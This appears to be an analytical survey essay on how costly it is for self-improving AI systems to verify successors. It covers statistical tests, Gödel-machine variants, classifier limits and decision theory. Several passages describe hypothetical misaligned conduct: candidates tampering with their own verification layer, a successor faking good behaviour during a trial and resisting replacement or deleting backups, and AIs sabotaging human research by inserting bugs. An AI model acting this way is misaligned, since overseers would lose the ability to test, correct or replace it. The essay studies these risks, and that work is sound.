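It also models an extreme case, in which better algorithms add nothing unless the developer has enough training computation to use them. An incumbent with fixed resources would then lose nothing by overlooking an improvement that works only at a scale it can't reach. The harmful mistakes would be about designs small enough for it to train one at full size, but too large for it to train every candidate that way.

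Loss is also easier to forecast than particular abilities. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39 percent of tasks scaled reliably. On other tasks, an ability may appear suddenly or get worse as models grow. Models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, but a successor may well be trained on different data.

Goals are probably even harder to check with a small copy, because it may be too weak to carry out the harmful plans the test is meant to detect. Its good behaviour is therefore little evidence of what the full-sized successor would do.

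## The cost of testing a successor

An incumbent that can't prove its successor is better, or run it on every possible input, can still test it on a sample. Suppose the successor solves 53 out of 100 tasks and the incumbent solves 50. The difference may be luck, and a system that makes thousands of such comparisons will sometimes mistake luck for improvement. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes a version of Schmidhuber's machine that tolerates a limited chance of error. The machine requires a statistical test, instead of a proof, to justify each change before making it.

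### One error budget for all attempts

In each test, the incumbent and one candidate attempt the same randomly drawn tasks. Each attempt is scored from 0 to 1, and the difference between the two scores on a task is one *pair*. The system has to choose the candidate before it draws the tasks. Otherwise it could try many candidates on the same tasks and pick one that scored highest by luck.

Let $\mu_k$ be the true average gain of the candidate at the $k$th attempt, over all tasks that could come up. A *false commitment* means installing a candidate with $\mu_k\leq 0$, which includes changes that make no difference. The test at attempt $k$ accepts such a candidate with probability at most $\alpha_k$.

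Scientists often set this probability at 5 percent for every test, but a system that tested 100 worthless candidates at that level could install about five of them. Wu and colleagues instead give the system a single budget $\delta$ for its whole life. With $\delta=0.05$, it can use

$$\alpha_k=\frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}$$

Attempt $k$ gets $\frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}$, which is 0.025 for the first attempt, about 0.008 for the second and about 0.000005 for the hundredth. Since $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}=\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}$, most terms cancel when the shares are added, and the total never exceeds 0.05. Failed attempts use up their share too, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

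The probability of making even one false commitment is then at most 5 percent over any number of attempts. The proof adds up the separate probabilities, so the attempts don't need to be independent, and each candidate can depend on everything that happened before. If the measure of success also stays the same, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every installed change is a real improvement.

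This guarantee is weaker than the one for the original Gödel machine, because the test compares two versions on one chosen score and doesn't measure what each would later become. A system can also satisfy the guarantee by rejecting every proposed successor. Wu and colleagues don't claim the statistics are new. They cite earlier work on medical prediction software, where a series of updates, each acceptably close to the last, can gradually make a product worse.

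### How many pairs a gain needs

For one simple test, Wu and colleagues give a number of pairs that is always sufficient:

$$n>\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\log\frac1\alpha}+\sqrt{\log\frac1\beta}\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $\mu$ is the true gain, $\alpha$ is the permitted probability of accepting a successor that is not an improvement, $\beta$ is the permitted probability of missing the gain, and the logarithms are natural. The table uses the budget above and $\beta=0.1$, so the test detects the gain at least 90 percent of the time.

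| Attempt | Pairs for a gain of 0.05 | Pairs for a gain of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 9,500 | 236,000 |
| 100th | 20,000 | 503,000 |
| 10,000th | 30,000 | 755,000 |

The number of earlier attempts matters fairly little, because the number of pairs needed depends on $\alpha$ only through its logarithm. The size of the gain matters much more. A gain one fifth as large needs 25 times as many pairs, and confirming five successive gains of 0.01 would take about 1.45 million pairs, roughly 150 times as many as a single gain of 0.05.

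Small gains are the hardest to confirm by testing. This complicates an obvious reply to Kruel, that a system could start with small changes because they take little computation to check, which may be true when the check is a proof. The system could run fewer tests by bundling several changes into one candidate, but it then wouldn't know which of them helped.

The formula overestimates how many pairs some changes need, because it doesn't account for how often the two versions disagree. Suppose the successor solves everything the incumbent solves, plus one more task in every hundred. An exact test can ignore pairs in which both succeed or both fail, since they don't favour either version. If the versions were equally good, six disagreements would all favour the successor one time in 64, which is rare enough for the first attempt. About 930 pairs give a 90 percent chance of finding those six.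 But if the successor gains 6 percent of tasks and loses 5 percent, the test needs roughly 11,500 pairs to confirm the same net gain. An edit with narrow effects may therefore be much easier to test than a retrained network, whose answer to almost any task can change.

Ruling out rare failures takes many trials. If a successor behaves well in $n$ independent trials, the incumbent can be 95 percent confident only that the successor's failure rate is below about $3/n$. Ruling out a rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. A rising average score doesn't show that failures are this rare, and Wu and colleagues say that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses.

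### Error rates and retained gains

Wu and colleagues first tested the method on a program that computes integrals by dividing an interval into pieces. The program could change the number of pieces, and its score was the share of 36 integrals it computed to within a set tolerance. They compared three rules for accepting changes. *Screening* uses eight pairs and accepts any positive average. The other two rules follow screening with a larger test, one at a fixed 5 percent level and the other under the shared budget.

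They also simulated sequences of candidates with known gains, where the score has no upper limit. The table gives averages over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds. For the simulations, it shows the gain of the best candidates.

| Experiment | Rule | Runs with a false commitment | Final score | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrals, tolerance 0.001 | Screening | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| | Fixed 5% level | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
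| | Shared budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Simulation, gain 0.25 | Fixed 5% level | 3.95% | 1.303 | 5,960 |
| | Shared budget | 0.15% | 1.254 | 7,135 |
| Simulation, gain 0.10 | Fixed 5% level | 3.95% | 0.121 | 6,524 |
| | Shared budget | 0.15% | 0.031 | 6,737 |

On the integrals, the shared budget used about nine times as many pairs as screening and raised the final score by less than two points. With a stricter tolerance of 0.0001, screening made no errors and reached the same final score with a third of the tests.

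The loss is larger in the last two rows. With gains of 0.10, the shared budget kept only about a quarter of the improvement that the fixed level achieved, and its extra strictness rejected many useful changes. It also reduced false commitments, but nearly all of those it prevented were to changes that made no difference. Even with the fixed level, at most one run in 2,000 installed a harmful change.

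The main problem was probably the limit of 512 pairs per test. At the tenth attempt, the formula requires about 3,700 pairs to confirm a gain of 0.10. The actual test had a 4.6 percent chance of accepting a candidate with that gain after it passed screening, and the best possible test with 512 pairs would have had only a 14.6 percent chance.

Wu and colleagues also ran the method on an image classifier. The program trained three continuations of the current model with different learning rates, chose the best on one set of images, and tested it against its parent on 25,000 random draws from another set. In the first round, the candidate was right and its parent wrong on 3,941 draws, and the reverse was true on 954, so the program installed the candidate. In the second round, the counts were 401 and 405, and the program kept the parent. In a final check on 12,804 unused images, the rejected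 candidate classified five more correctly than its parent.

Each confirmation took about 31 seconds of computing, less than 1 percent of the roughly 70 minutes it took to produce the candidate by training the three continuations. But if the second candidate's tiny lead was real, confirming it would take roughly three million fresh images, and the confirmation set had only 49,968. The program can reuse those images, but that shows only how the models compare on them. A system with fixed resources may therefore run out of test data before it runs out of computation.

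### The part that must stay unmodified

The guarantee holds only if candidates cannot interfere with the test. Wu and colleagues' *protected verification layer* contains the evaluator, the access to confirmation data, the code for the statistical test and the record of the error budget. A candidate that could rewrite this layer might reset the attempt counter or learn the test questions in advance.

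Approval under the old test doesn't cover a change to the test itself, so a new test needs a separate argument that it is valid. The system can therefore modify everything except the way it judges modifications. This is much like using a fixed proof checker, and it has the same drawback that the system cannot correct flaws in the checker. In the simulations, the test used a setting that made it poor at detecting gains of 0.10, and a system with that test in its protected layer could not have fixed it. The system also could not fix a mistake in the choice of score.

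### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known self-modifying programs use far fewer tests than these certificates require. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. At each step, an agent studies its test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The language model does not change, so all the improvement comes from the program around it.

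Every version that still runs and can edit code goes into an archive. The program can pick any archived version as a parent, but favours those with high scores and few offspring. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had added more precise editing tools and had started making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best.

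One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues limited testing by giving each new agent ten tasks, then 50 more if it could still edit code. Only agents that scored over 40 percent and ranked in the archive's top two got another 140. Testing all 80 agents on 200 tasks would have taken 16,000 attempts, while the first two stages took at most 4,800.

The smaller samples made the scores noisy. At a 50 percent success rate, a score from 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 points. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14 percent on both. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to exaggerate the selected agent's ability, but the overall rise is much too large to be luck.

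Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A statistical Gödel machine would have rejected both. But putting a version in the archive doesn't commit anyone to using it, so a system could explore with small tests and certify only the final version, before installing it. The certificate would need fresh tasks, because the search would already have selected for success on the old ones.

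### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

An agent's own score is a weak guide to how good its descendants will be. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of only 0.29 between the Darwin machine's estimates and the best score among an agent's descendants on 60 SWE-bench tasks. Their own machine pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants (a *clade*), which raises the correlation to 0.78. Both figures give more weight to agents with more tests. Pooling also makes each test more informative, because one result provides information about every ancestor.

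The machine runs one task at a time and, after each result, either tests an existing agent again or creates a new one. If an agent fails nine tasks in a row, the Darwin machine keeps testing it until the stage ends, while this machine will usually switch to a more promising option. It creates a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. With 800 tests, it can create about 55 agents and give each fewer than 15 tests on average. At 60 tests each, 800 tests would cover only 13 agents.

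Wang and colleagues gave both machines 800 tests and the same starting agent:

| | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| Darwin | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

Both machines ran 800 tests, so the saving in the table is in processor time. Wang and colleagues attribute the saving to running tests and modifications in parallel, with each processor starting a new job as soon as it finishes the last. The machine's higher scores are the evidence that it also selected more useful tests, but this evidence is fairly thin, since the machine's lead on SWE-bench is 34 solved tasks to 32.

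The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper proves that a machine with perfect knowledge of each clade's potential could make the same choices as the original Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that proofs don't use up any of the budget, so it can't help determine whether a budget is large enough for checking.

A longer run used the full set of 500 SWE-bench tasks and a stronger starting agent. Over 8,000 tests, the score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 percent, or about 980 tests per percentage point gained, compared with 48 in the smaller run. The two runs used different task sets, so this is only a rough comparison, but it fits the pattern that gains require more tests as a system improves.

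### Later machines and the price of a certificate

Several groups built on this work in 2026. *Group-Evolving Agents*, which describes agents that share what they have learned, gives the clearest account of testing costs. Benchmark runs were the main expense, both for its own method and for a Darwin machine producing the same number of agents. The paper estimates that a full search costs about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, running 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $370, or about $6 each.

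At that price, a statistical certificate for a gain of 0.05 would cost about $117,000, nine times the cost of the whole search that produced the candidate. It requires 9,500 pairs, or 19,000 runs, because both versions attempt every task. A certificate for a gain of 0.01 would cost $2.9 million. Exact tests could reduce these figures considerably, and a smaller model on Polyglot costs only about 33 cents a task. But testing is still far more expensive than it was for the image classifier, because each test is a whole programming job rather than a single prediction.

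In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) tried to reduce testing by predicting which edits would work. Their program first tests 96 edits and fits a simple formula that predicts an edit's success from its parent's score and eight numbers describing the edit. It then generates eight edits at a time and tests only the one with the best prediction. They gave this method and the Huxley machine's selection rule the same number of tests, 8,496 on one benchmark and 9,280 on Polyglot.

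On the first benchmark, a set of short programming problems called HumanEval+, agents using GPT-4o scored 87.0 percent with prediction and 85.1 percent with the Huxley rule. The difference may be due to chance, since its 95 percent interval runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the scores were 86.6 and 86.5 percent. On Polyglot, prediction scored 1.2 points higher with Claude and 2.7 points higher with GPT-4o.

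Fitting the formula took 6,144 tests, about two thirds of the Polyglot budget and nearly three quarters of the other budget. The predictions were also weak, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. The method would look better if a system could reuse the formula in many later searches, but Darzi and colleagues fitted a new one for every run.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) changes the evaluators along with the agents. One run produces a writer of scientific papers and its reviewers, and another produces a prover and a grader. This might keep the tests challenging as the agents improve, but it gives up the fixed score that Wu and colleagues need for their guarantee, since a rising score could come from a better prover or a more lenient grader. One of the comparison experiments stopped at 1,024 evaluations to limit the total cost.

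### Why tests get longer

Short tasks can't show which of two versions is better once both can solve them. Darzi and colleagues report a score of 78.3 percent for the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench. That leaves 13 unsolved tasks, and one lucky success would raise the score by 1.7 points. Testing a better successor would soon require a larger set or harder problems.

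Harder problems usually take longer. METR, a research organization, measures how long a task AI systems can complete, based on the time a skilled person takes to do it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. If a new test set had 100 tasks of 32 hours each, having a person do each one once would take 3,200 hours, close to two working years. Builders would pay for this work once per test set, but they would pay for the successor's attempts every time they tested it.

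Longer tasks also slow the improvement cycle. A thousand one-day tests take at least a day, even with enough processors to run them all in parallel. If resources are fixed, the system can't add processors, so the delay grows with both the number of tests and their length.

Tests are also easiest to run in a few fields. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69 percent measured their progress against something a computer can check, such as program tests or an answer key. In a separate count of 55 improvement loops across 22 fields, 53 relied on automatic tests, on simulations or on reproducing a published result. One involved a physical procedure and one relied on expert judgement. Eight fields had no such loop.

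Models know a fair amount about five fields in which researchers have built hardly any loops: economics, clinical decisions, law, history and philosophy. Tan and colleagues find that how a field checks its answers predicts the number of loops better than the ability of current models does. This suggests that self-improving programs have so far worked mainly where testing is cheap. A system improving at medicine or law might need an expert's time for every pair, which would make samples of thousands hard to afford.

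### Scrivens's limit on classifiers

Judging a change without running the successor, for instance with a classifier trained to recognize unsafe changes, would take much less computation. But Scrivens (2026) argues in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that no such classifier can let a system keep changing forever while limiting its total risk.

At step $n$, let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the classifier accepts an unsafe change, and $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens wants the sum of all the $\delta_n$ to be finite and the sum of all the $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ to be infinite. He calls the second sum "utility", but it counts every safe change the classifier accepts, including those that improve nothing. He then shows that

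$$\mathrm{TPR}_n\leq C\,\delta_n^{\beta}$$

where $C$ measures how different safe and unsafe changes look to the classifier, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the $\beta$ in the sample-size formula). As the classifier gets stricter about unsafe changes, it must also reject more and more safe ones. If the permitted risk falls like $1/n^p$ with $p>1$, both sums are finite, and the system eventually stops changing.

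He also calculates the limit for a finite number of steps. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart, and the $\delta_n$ may add up to 1. Over a million steps, the best classifier accepts at most about 87 safe changes, while a method that could safely accept half of the safe changes would accept 500,000. Over 100 steps, the classifier could accept about nine, which might be enough for a short project.

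The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap in whatever features the classifier sees, so that no set of features belongs only to safe changes. It also assumes that the parameters vary continuously and that the mix of proposals stays the same over time, though Scrivens relaxes this last assumption for risks that fall quickly enough.

Scrivens lists exceptions to his results. If the permitted risk falls very slowly, for example as $1/(n\ln^2 n)$, a classifier might meet both conditions, although his limit for a finite number of steps still applies. The results may not hold for parameters that take only discrete values, as in many compressed networks. They also don't apply if the designers restrict changes to a region they have already shown to be safe.

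His alternative is to measure how far a change moves the parameters. If the current version stays at least a margin $m$ from danger, and moving the parameters by one unit shifts the outcome by at most $L$, then any change smaller than $m/L$ is safe. Checking the distance takes almost no computation, but the rule requires knowing $L$. For the language model GPT-2, Scrivens estimated $L$ from 100 random probes and multiplied the result by five, so the guarantee still depends on a sample. Only eight of the 100 changes he tried outside the permitted distance were unsafe, so the rule also rejects many safe changes.

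*Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), the companion paper, reports that all 18 classifiers tested failed, including one that was perfect on its training data. It also reports a way to go beyond the permitted distance by verifying a new starting point and measuring again from there, though the safety margin can shrink in the process. Its safety check for language models used only ten prompts.

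The distance rule is itself a yes-or-no classifier that uses a single number. The theorem doesn't apply to it because only safe changes have small distances, and the theorem assumes that the classifier's features can't single out safe changes in this way. So the result seems to be mainly about how much information the judge has, and less about a difference between classifying and verifying.

Running the successor is one way to get more information. In the million-step example, suppose the overlap comes entirely from random noise in one measurement. Averaging 36 independent measurements would put the two groups six standard deviations apart, and the same risk budget would then allow about 890,000 safe changes per million instead of 87. Averaging doesn't help if unsafe successors behave exactly like safe ones in every situation the tests cover.

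Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence from one attempt can favour a candidate only up to a fixed maximum strength, then under a shared error budget the expected number of accepted changes is finite. For tests with 512 yes-or-no observations, their bound is more than $10^{152}$ changes, so it wouldn't stop any real system. To avoid the limit, a system has to make its tests larger as the permitted error shrinks. For gains of a constant size, the ten-thousandth attempt needs only about three times as many pairs as the first.

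## How much checking is worth its price

A system can always run one more check on its successor, so it needs a rule for when to stop. One possible rule is to run a check only if the information it provides would improve the system's decision, on average, by enough to justify the resources it uses. At any point the system can adopt the successor, reject it, or run another check and then face the same choice again.

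### A worked example

Suppose a change gains 100 units with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses $L$ units. The units could be hours of computation. Adopting the change unchecked gains $70-0.3L$ on average, and rejecting it gains nothing. With a perfect check, the system adopts the change only when it is good, so it gains 70 on average before paying for the check. The check is worth the difference between 70 and the better of the two unchecked options:

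$$70-\max(0,\;70-0.3L)=\min(0.3L,\;70)$$

| Loss if the change is bad | Average result of adopting unchecked | Most a perfect check is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64 | 6 |
| 200 | 10 | 60 |
| 10,000 | −2,930 | 70 |

When the loss is 20, the system would adopt the change even without the check, so the check saves it only an average of 6 units. When the loss is 10,000, it would never adopt the change unchecked, so the check lets it collect gains averaging 70 that it would otherwise give up. The check can't be worth more than 70, however large the loss, because the system can avoid the loss without a check by leaving itself unchanged.

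If the check costs 80, the system should stay as it is when the loss is 10,000, but adopt the change unchecked when the loss is only 200, because the gamble is then favourable. Staying as it is and adopting the change unchecked are equally good at a loss of about 233.

A system that follows this rule never expects to spend more on checking a change than it would gain from the change. So on average, verification can't leave it worse off than if it had never considered changing. But if every useful change takes too many resources to check and is too risky to adopt unchecked, the system will stop improving, as Kruel described in 2011.

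The probability and the loss are hard to know. If a bad change usually loses 20 units but has a 1 percent chance of losing 10,000, the average loss is about 120. The check is then worth 36 units instead of 6, and a system that overlooked the rare case would do far too little checking.

### Imperfect and repeated tests

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test passes 90 percent of good changes and 20 percent of bad ones. If adopting a bad change loses 200, adopting only the changes that pass gains $63-12=51$ on average, compared with 10 for adopting every change unchecked, so the test is worth 41.

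The same test is worth nothing in the other two cases, because a test has value only if some result would change the decision. With a loss of 20, the system should adopt the change even if it fails, since the possible gain still outweighs the possible loss. With a loss of 10,000, it should reject the change even if it passes.

Several tests together can be valuable even when a single test is not. With a loss of 10,000, adopting only changes that pass three independent tests gains about 27 units on average, before subtracting the cost of the tests. If the system stops at the first failure, it runs about 2.3 tests on average, which cost about 11 units in total at 5 units each.

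A system that runs another test only if that test alone is worth running may never run the first one. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) call this the *myopic* policy in *Selecting Computations* and point out that it tends to stop too early. They prove that whenever the myopic policy runs another test, the best policy does too, so the myopic policy never continues testing for too long.

The example assumes that the tests are independent. If every bad change that passes the first test also passes the others, three passes are no better evidence than one, and the system should still reject the change.

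### Deciding how long to decide

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left out checking, but he also helped work out how much thought to put into a decision. In 1968 he proposed that a chess program choose which lines of play to examine by how much each was likely to improve its move. He later used the term *Type II rationality* for an agent that deliberates the optimal amount before it acts.

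Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this into a theory of *metareasoning*, or reasoning about which reasoning to do, and applied it to the board game Othello. They defined the *value of a computation* as the expected improvement in the decision, if the agent continues optimally afterwards, minus the cost of that computation and any that follow. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, the agent stops computing and acts once no computation has a positive value.

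Hay and colleagues show that the best policy's average number of tests is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one test. If a perfect check is worth 60 units and each test costs half a unit, the best policy runs no more than 120 tests on average. A certificate that always took 9,500 pairs of tests would in that case be worth obtaining only if each pair cost less than about 0.006 units.

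This limit applies only to the average, and testing for a particular decision can cost much more. In one example, the known option succeeds half the time, and the new option succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. Each success in a test of the new option doubles the odds that it is better, and each failure halves them. Any two results cancel out with probability 4/9, which leaves the system as uncertain as before. If the cost per test is low enough, the system should then keep testing. The total cost may eventually exceed the value of the decision, even though the system was right to run every test.

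There can also be a firm limit. Suppose the incumbent's success rate is $\lambda$ and the successor's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Let $c$ be the cost of a test, as a fraction of the difference in value between always succeeding and always failing. Then the best policy never runs more than

$$\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{c}-3$$

tests. If the incumbent succeeds half the time and $c$ is 0.001, the limit is 247. If it succeeds 90 percent of the time, the limit is 87.

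But working out the best policy also takes computation, so the system must decide how much to use, which takes more computation, and so on. The statistician Leonard Savage raised a version of this problem in 1967. Under expected utility theory, someone who bets on a remote digit of π must work out the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking without creating a paradox.

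*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) argues that an agent can settle on a choice even when it must also decide how to decide. Suppose an agent can take $100, or take a gamble that pays $200 unless a certain 500-digit number is prime. It can guess, test the number, or first look for a better test, and each option brings new uncertainty. Lipman proves that if we keep adding ways to resolve the uncertainty, possibly for uncountably many rounds, the list of options eventually stops growing. The complete list includes every way of choosing among its own items, and the agent picks the one that looks best to it.

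The proof shows that the theory is consistent, but it doesn't help a real system much. Thorstad (2022) objects in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* that each further level of deliberation takes much more work and soon adds little, so these infinite problems hardly resemble the ones that limited agents face. Even one level of reasoning about how to deliberate can be difficult. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) prove in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that deciding how to divide thinking time among several problems is NP-complete when the agent can stop work on each at any time and use its best answer so far.

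The regress matters much less when tests take a long time. With a limit of 247 tests, the best policy only has to cover about 31,000 combinations of successes and failures. A computer can work through those in far less time than it takes to test a coding agent once.

When each test is a quick simulation, a simple stopping rule may be better. Hay and colleagues modified a program that plays Go on a small board so that it stopped simulating when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a fixed threshold. The program saved the unused simulations for later moves and chose its simulations differently. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64 percent of its games against the standard version. They chose the threshold by trying several values, so experience can provide a workable stopping rule without further levels of reasoning.

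### Which mistakes can be undone

Being able to undo a bad change reduces the loss it causes, which makes checking less valuable. Suppose a bad change would lose 200 units, but a backup limits the loss to 20. Adopting the change unchecked then gains 64 units on average instead of 10, and a perfect check is worth 6 units instead of 60. The backup is worth up to 54 units and may require far fewer resources than a proof.

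Keeping the old version as a backup works best when the risk is that the successor will be slower. Slowness is usually obvious once the successor runs on ordinary work, and the incumbent can switch back having lost only some time. The incumbent therefore hardly needs a proof that the new version is faster, unless the slow cases are rare or a delay would do serious damage.

Correctness errors are harder to undo. If a sorting routine deletes one record in a million, restoring the old program doesn't restore the records. The system must also keep the original data and detect the fault before anyone acts on the results. For a program that sends payments or controls machinery, restoring a backup may come too late, so a proof of correctness is worth more.

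Staged adoption limits the damage by giving the successor a little of the work at first. Suppose a bad successor would lose 10,000 units at a steady rate over its life, and a trial lasting 1 percent of that time is certain to expose it. The loss falls to 100, and adopting the successor gains about 40 on average. But if the whole loss would come from a single rare accident, the trial would probably reveal nothing, and the system would adopt the successor with nearly all of the risk still ahead.

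A trial and the option of going back to the original both work worst when the successor has different goals. Such a successor might behave well during the trial if it expected to be replaced otherwise, and it might resist being replaced later. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who comments on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, argued there that it would want to preserve its own goals and so would not want to go back to the original.

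Whether the old version can be restored depends on the successor's abilities as well as its goals. If the incumbent or its human operators control the hardware and the successor can't get around them, they can still restore the old version, but a backup the successor can delete offers no protection.

Steunebrink described the danger that a system disables itself and the danger that it loses control of a separate successor. Avoiding one can mean accepting the other. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, calls this the halting-rebellion trade-off.

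### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

Salib's comment defended his larger argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that many AIs capable of improving themselves would have good reason not to. People fear that a very capable AI with the wrong goals could harm them, and he argues that an AI should fear a more capable successor for the same reason.

His example is an AI that makes paper clips and sets out to build a better clip-maker. It could give the successor a copy of its own *objective function*, the formula used to reward it during training. But if the formula rewards each machine only for the clips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal.

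They could avoid this by sharing a single formula, but the first AI may not value what the formula rewards. If training rewarded it for bending metal into clips, it may have come to value the bending. A successor trained on the same formula might discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. The first AI would consider that successor a failure, even though it would make more clips.

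Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, and they have seen it in simple systems. In one experiment, an AI learned to collect keys and open chests, but only opening chests earned a reward. During training, there were always more chests than keys. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of them.

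The first AI could try to copy its real goals instead of the formula, but it would have to find them among billions of parameters, which Salib says is also one of the main obstacles for people trying to align AI. Exact copies would have the same goals, but they would still be rivals if each wanted to bend as much metal as possible *itself*.

In terms of the earlier example, Salib's AI faces a very large loss and has no good way to check its successor. If the gain is 100 and the loss is 10,000, it should change without a check only if it is more than 99 percent sure that its successor will share its goals.

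Salib also considers whether an AI would recognize the danger in time. He expects AIs to learn to see the risk first, then to improve themselves, and only later to make sure that a successor keeps their goals. He reasons that an AI can't solve the alignment problem without understanding the risk. To improve itself, it needs to understand its own goals and be an expert in machine learning. And since a capable AI with the right goals is just one kind of capable AI, building any capable AI should be easier than building one with the right goals.

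Salib thinks aligning AI is harder than improving it, so he predicts that AIs will stop improving themselves at roughly human ability until they solve alignment, provided they can influence the decision. If alignment turned out to be easier, he adds, people would probably solve it soon, because they can already improve AI.

### Replies to Salib

Many improvements carry little risk to a system's goals. An AI could move to a faster processor, add memory, or install a faster routine that it has proved equivalent to the old one. Salib accepts that faster hardware is relatively safe, but he thinks a very large speed-up might change an AI's priorities and that building a chip factory would attract human attention. A long series of safe changes might still take a system well past the level where he expects it to plateau.

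AI systems may also not gain abilities in the expected order. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own code without first having to understand its goals, because an outside benchmark showed which versions were better. Salib calls such unaware tools a serious danger when people use them to improve AI, but he doesn't count them as self-improving in his sense. His argument therefore covers only systems that choose to improve themselves to achieve their own goals.

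Even among those systems, the caution he describes may vary. An AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible may be able to check a successor more easily than one whose goal is to protect human welfare in all its detail. Concern about changing goals would then restrain the second AI more than the first, the opposite of what people would want.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. It also suggests that an AI might design a successor that is much easier to understand. Checking the successor would then take less effort, and Salib's argument would be much weaker. So the disagreement is partly about how much effort it takes to check a successor's goals, which nobody has measured.

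Salib's argument is weakest where it assumes that staying the same is safe. As he points out, developers tend to stop running old models when they have better ones. In the example with a loss of 10,000, adopting the change unchecked loses 2,930 on average. If the AI expected to lose more than that by staying unchanged, it would do better to adopt the change unchecked. It might also prefer a successor that shared most of its goals to one that people designed without consulting it.

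*The Explosion Afraid of Itself* (2026) describes a mathematical model with both tendencies. Its agents use *active inference*, choosing actions to reduce their uncertainty and bring about the outcomes they prefer. Changing how such an agent perceives the world incurs a penalty that grows at least as fast as the square of the change, because the agent can't easily predict what its successor would see. Changes to its preferences are also penalized, but that protection weakens when the agent is desperate. The simulations used models with at most 1,738 parameters, so they are a consistency check on the mathematics and provide little evidence about large AI systems.

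### What competition does to checking

Competition increases what a system gives up by checking, because checking takes time. Suppose systems A and B are each considering the change that gains 100 units with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses 200. A perfect check uses up 20 units, so a system with no rival would gain an average of 50 by checking and 10 by skipping the check. Suppose also that if only one system skips the check, it gets ahead and takes 60 units from the other. In each cell, A's average result comes first.

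| | B checks | B skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | 50, 50 | −10, 70 |
| **A skips the check** | 70, −10 | 10, 10 |

Each system does better by skipping the check, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up with 10 when they could have had 50 if both had checked, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Checking still uses 20 units directly, but it now also loses 60 in advantage. The total loss of 80 is more than the 60 that the check is worth. Any advantage above 40 would also make checking a net loss.

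Systems that decide on tests one at a time would cut back similarly. If the delay made each test ten times as expensive, the earlier limit of 247 tests would fall to 22.

The more a system would lose from a bad change, the larger the advantage from rushing must be to justify skipping the check. If a bad change would lose 10,000 units and the system bears the whole loss, the advantage must be worth more than 2,980. But if the system bears only 200 units and other people bear the rest, an advantage of just over 40 is enough. Competition is therefore most likely to reduce the checks that mainly protect others.

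The outcome also depends on how much a system gains by rushing ahead of a careful rival. Suppose that gain is only 30, but a system still loses 60 if it falls behind a rival that rushes. Each system then prefers to check if the other checks, and to skip the check if the other skips it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Salib suggests that AI development may have this structure, and that such cases may be somewhat easier to resolve than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side still needs good reason to believe that the other is checking.

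Salib thinks AIs might cooperate more easily than people do. They could show each other their code, or predict what an exact copy will do from what they would do themselves. At first, there may be only a few of them. But code is useful evidence only if the other side can understand it, and the parts that matter may be as hard to interpret as the goals. People would also keep building new AIs, so more of them would have to cooperate. Salib speculates that the existing AIs might respond by sabotaging human research, for example by adding bugs to researchers' code.

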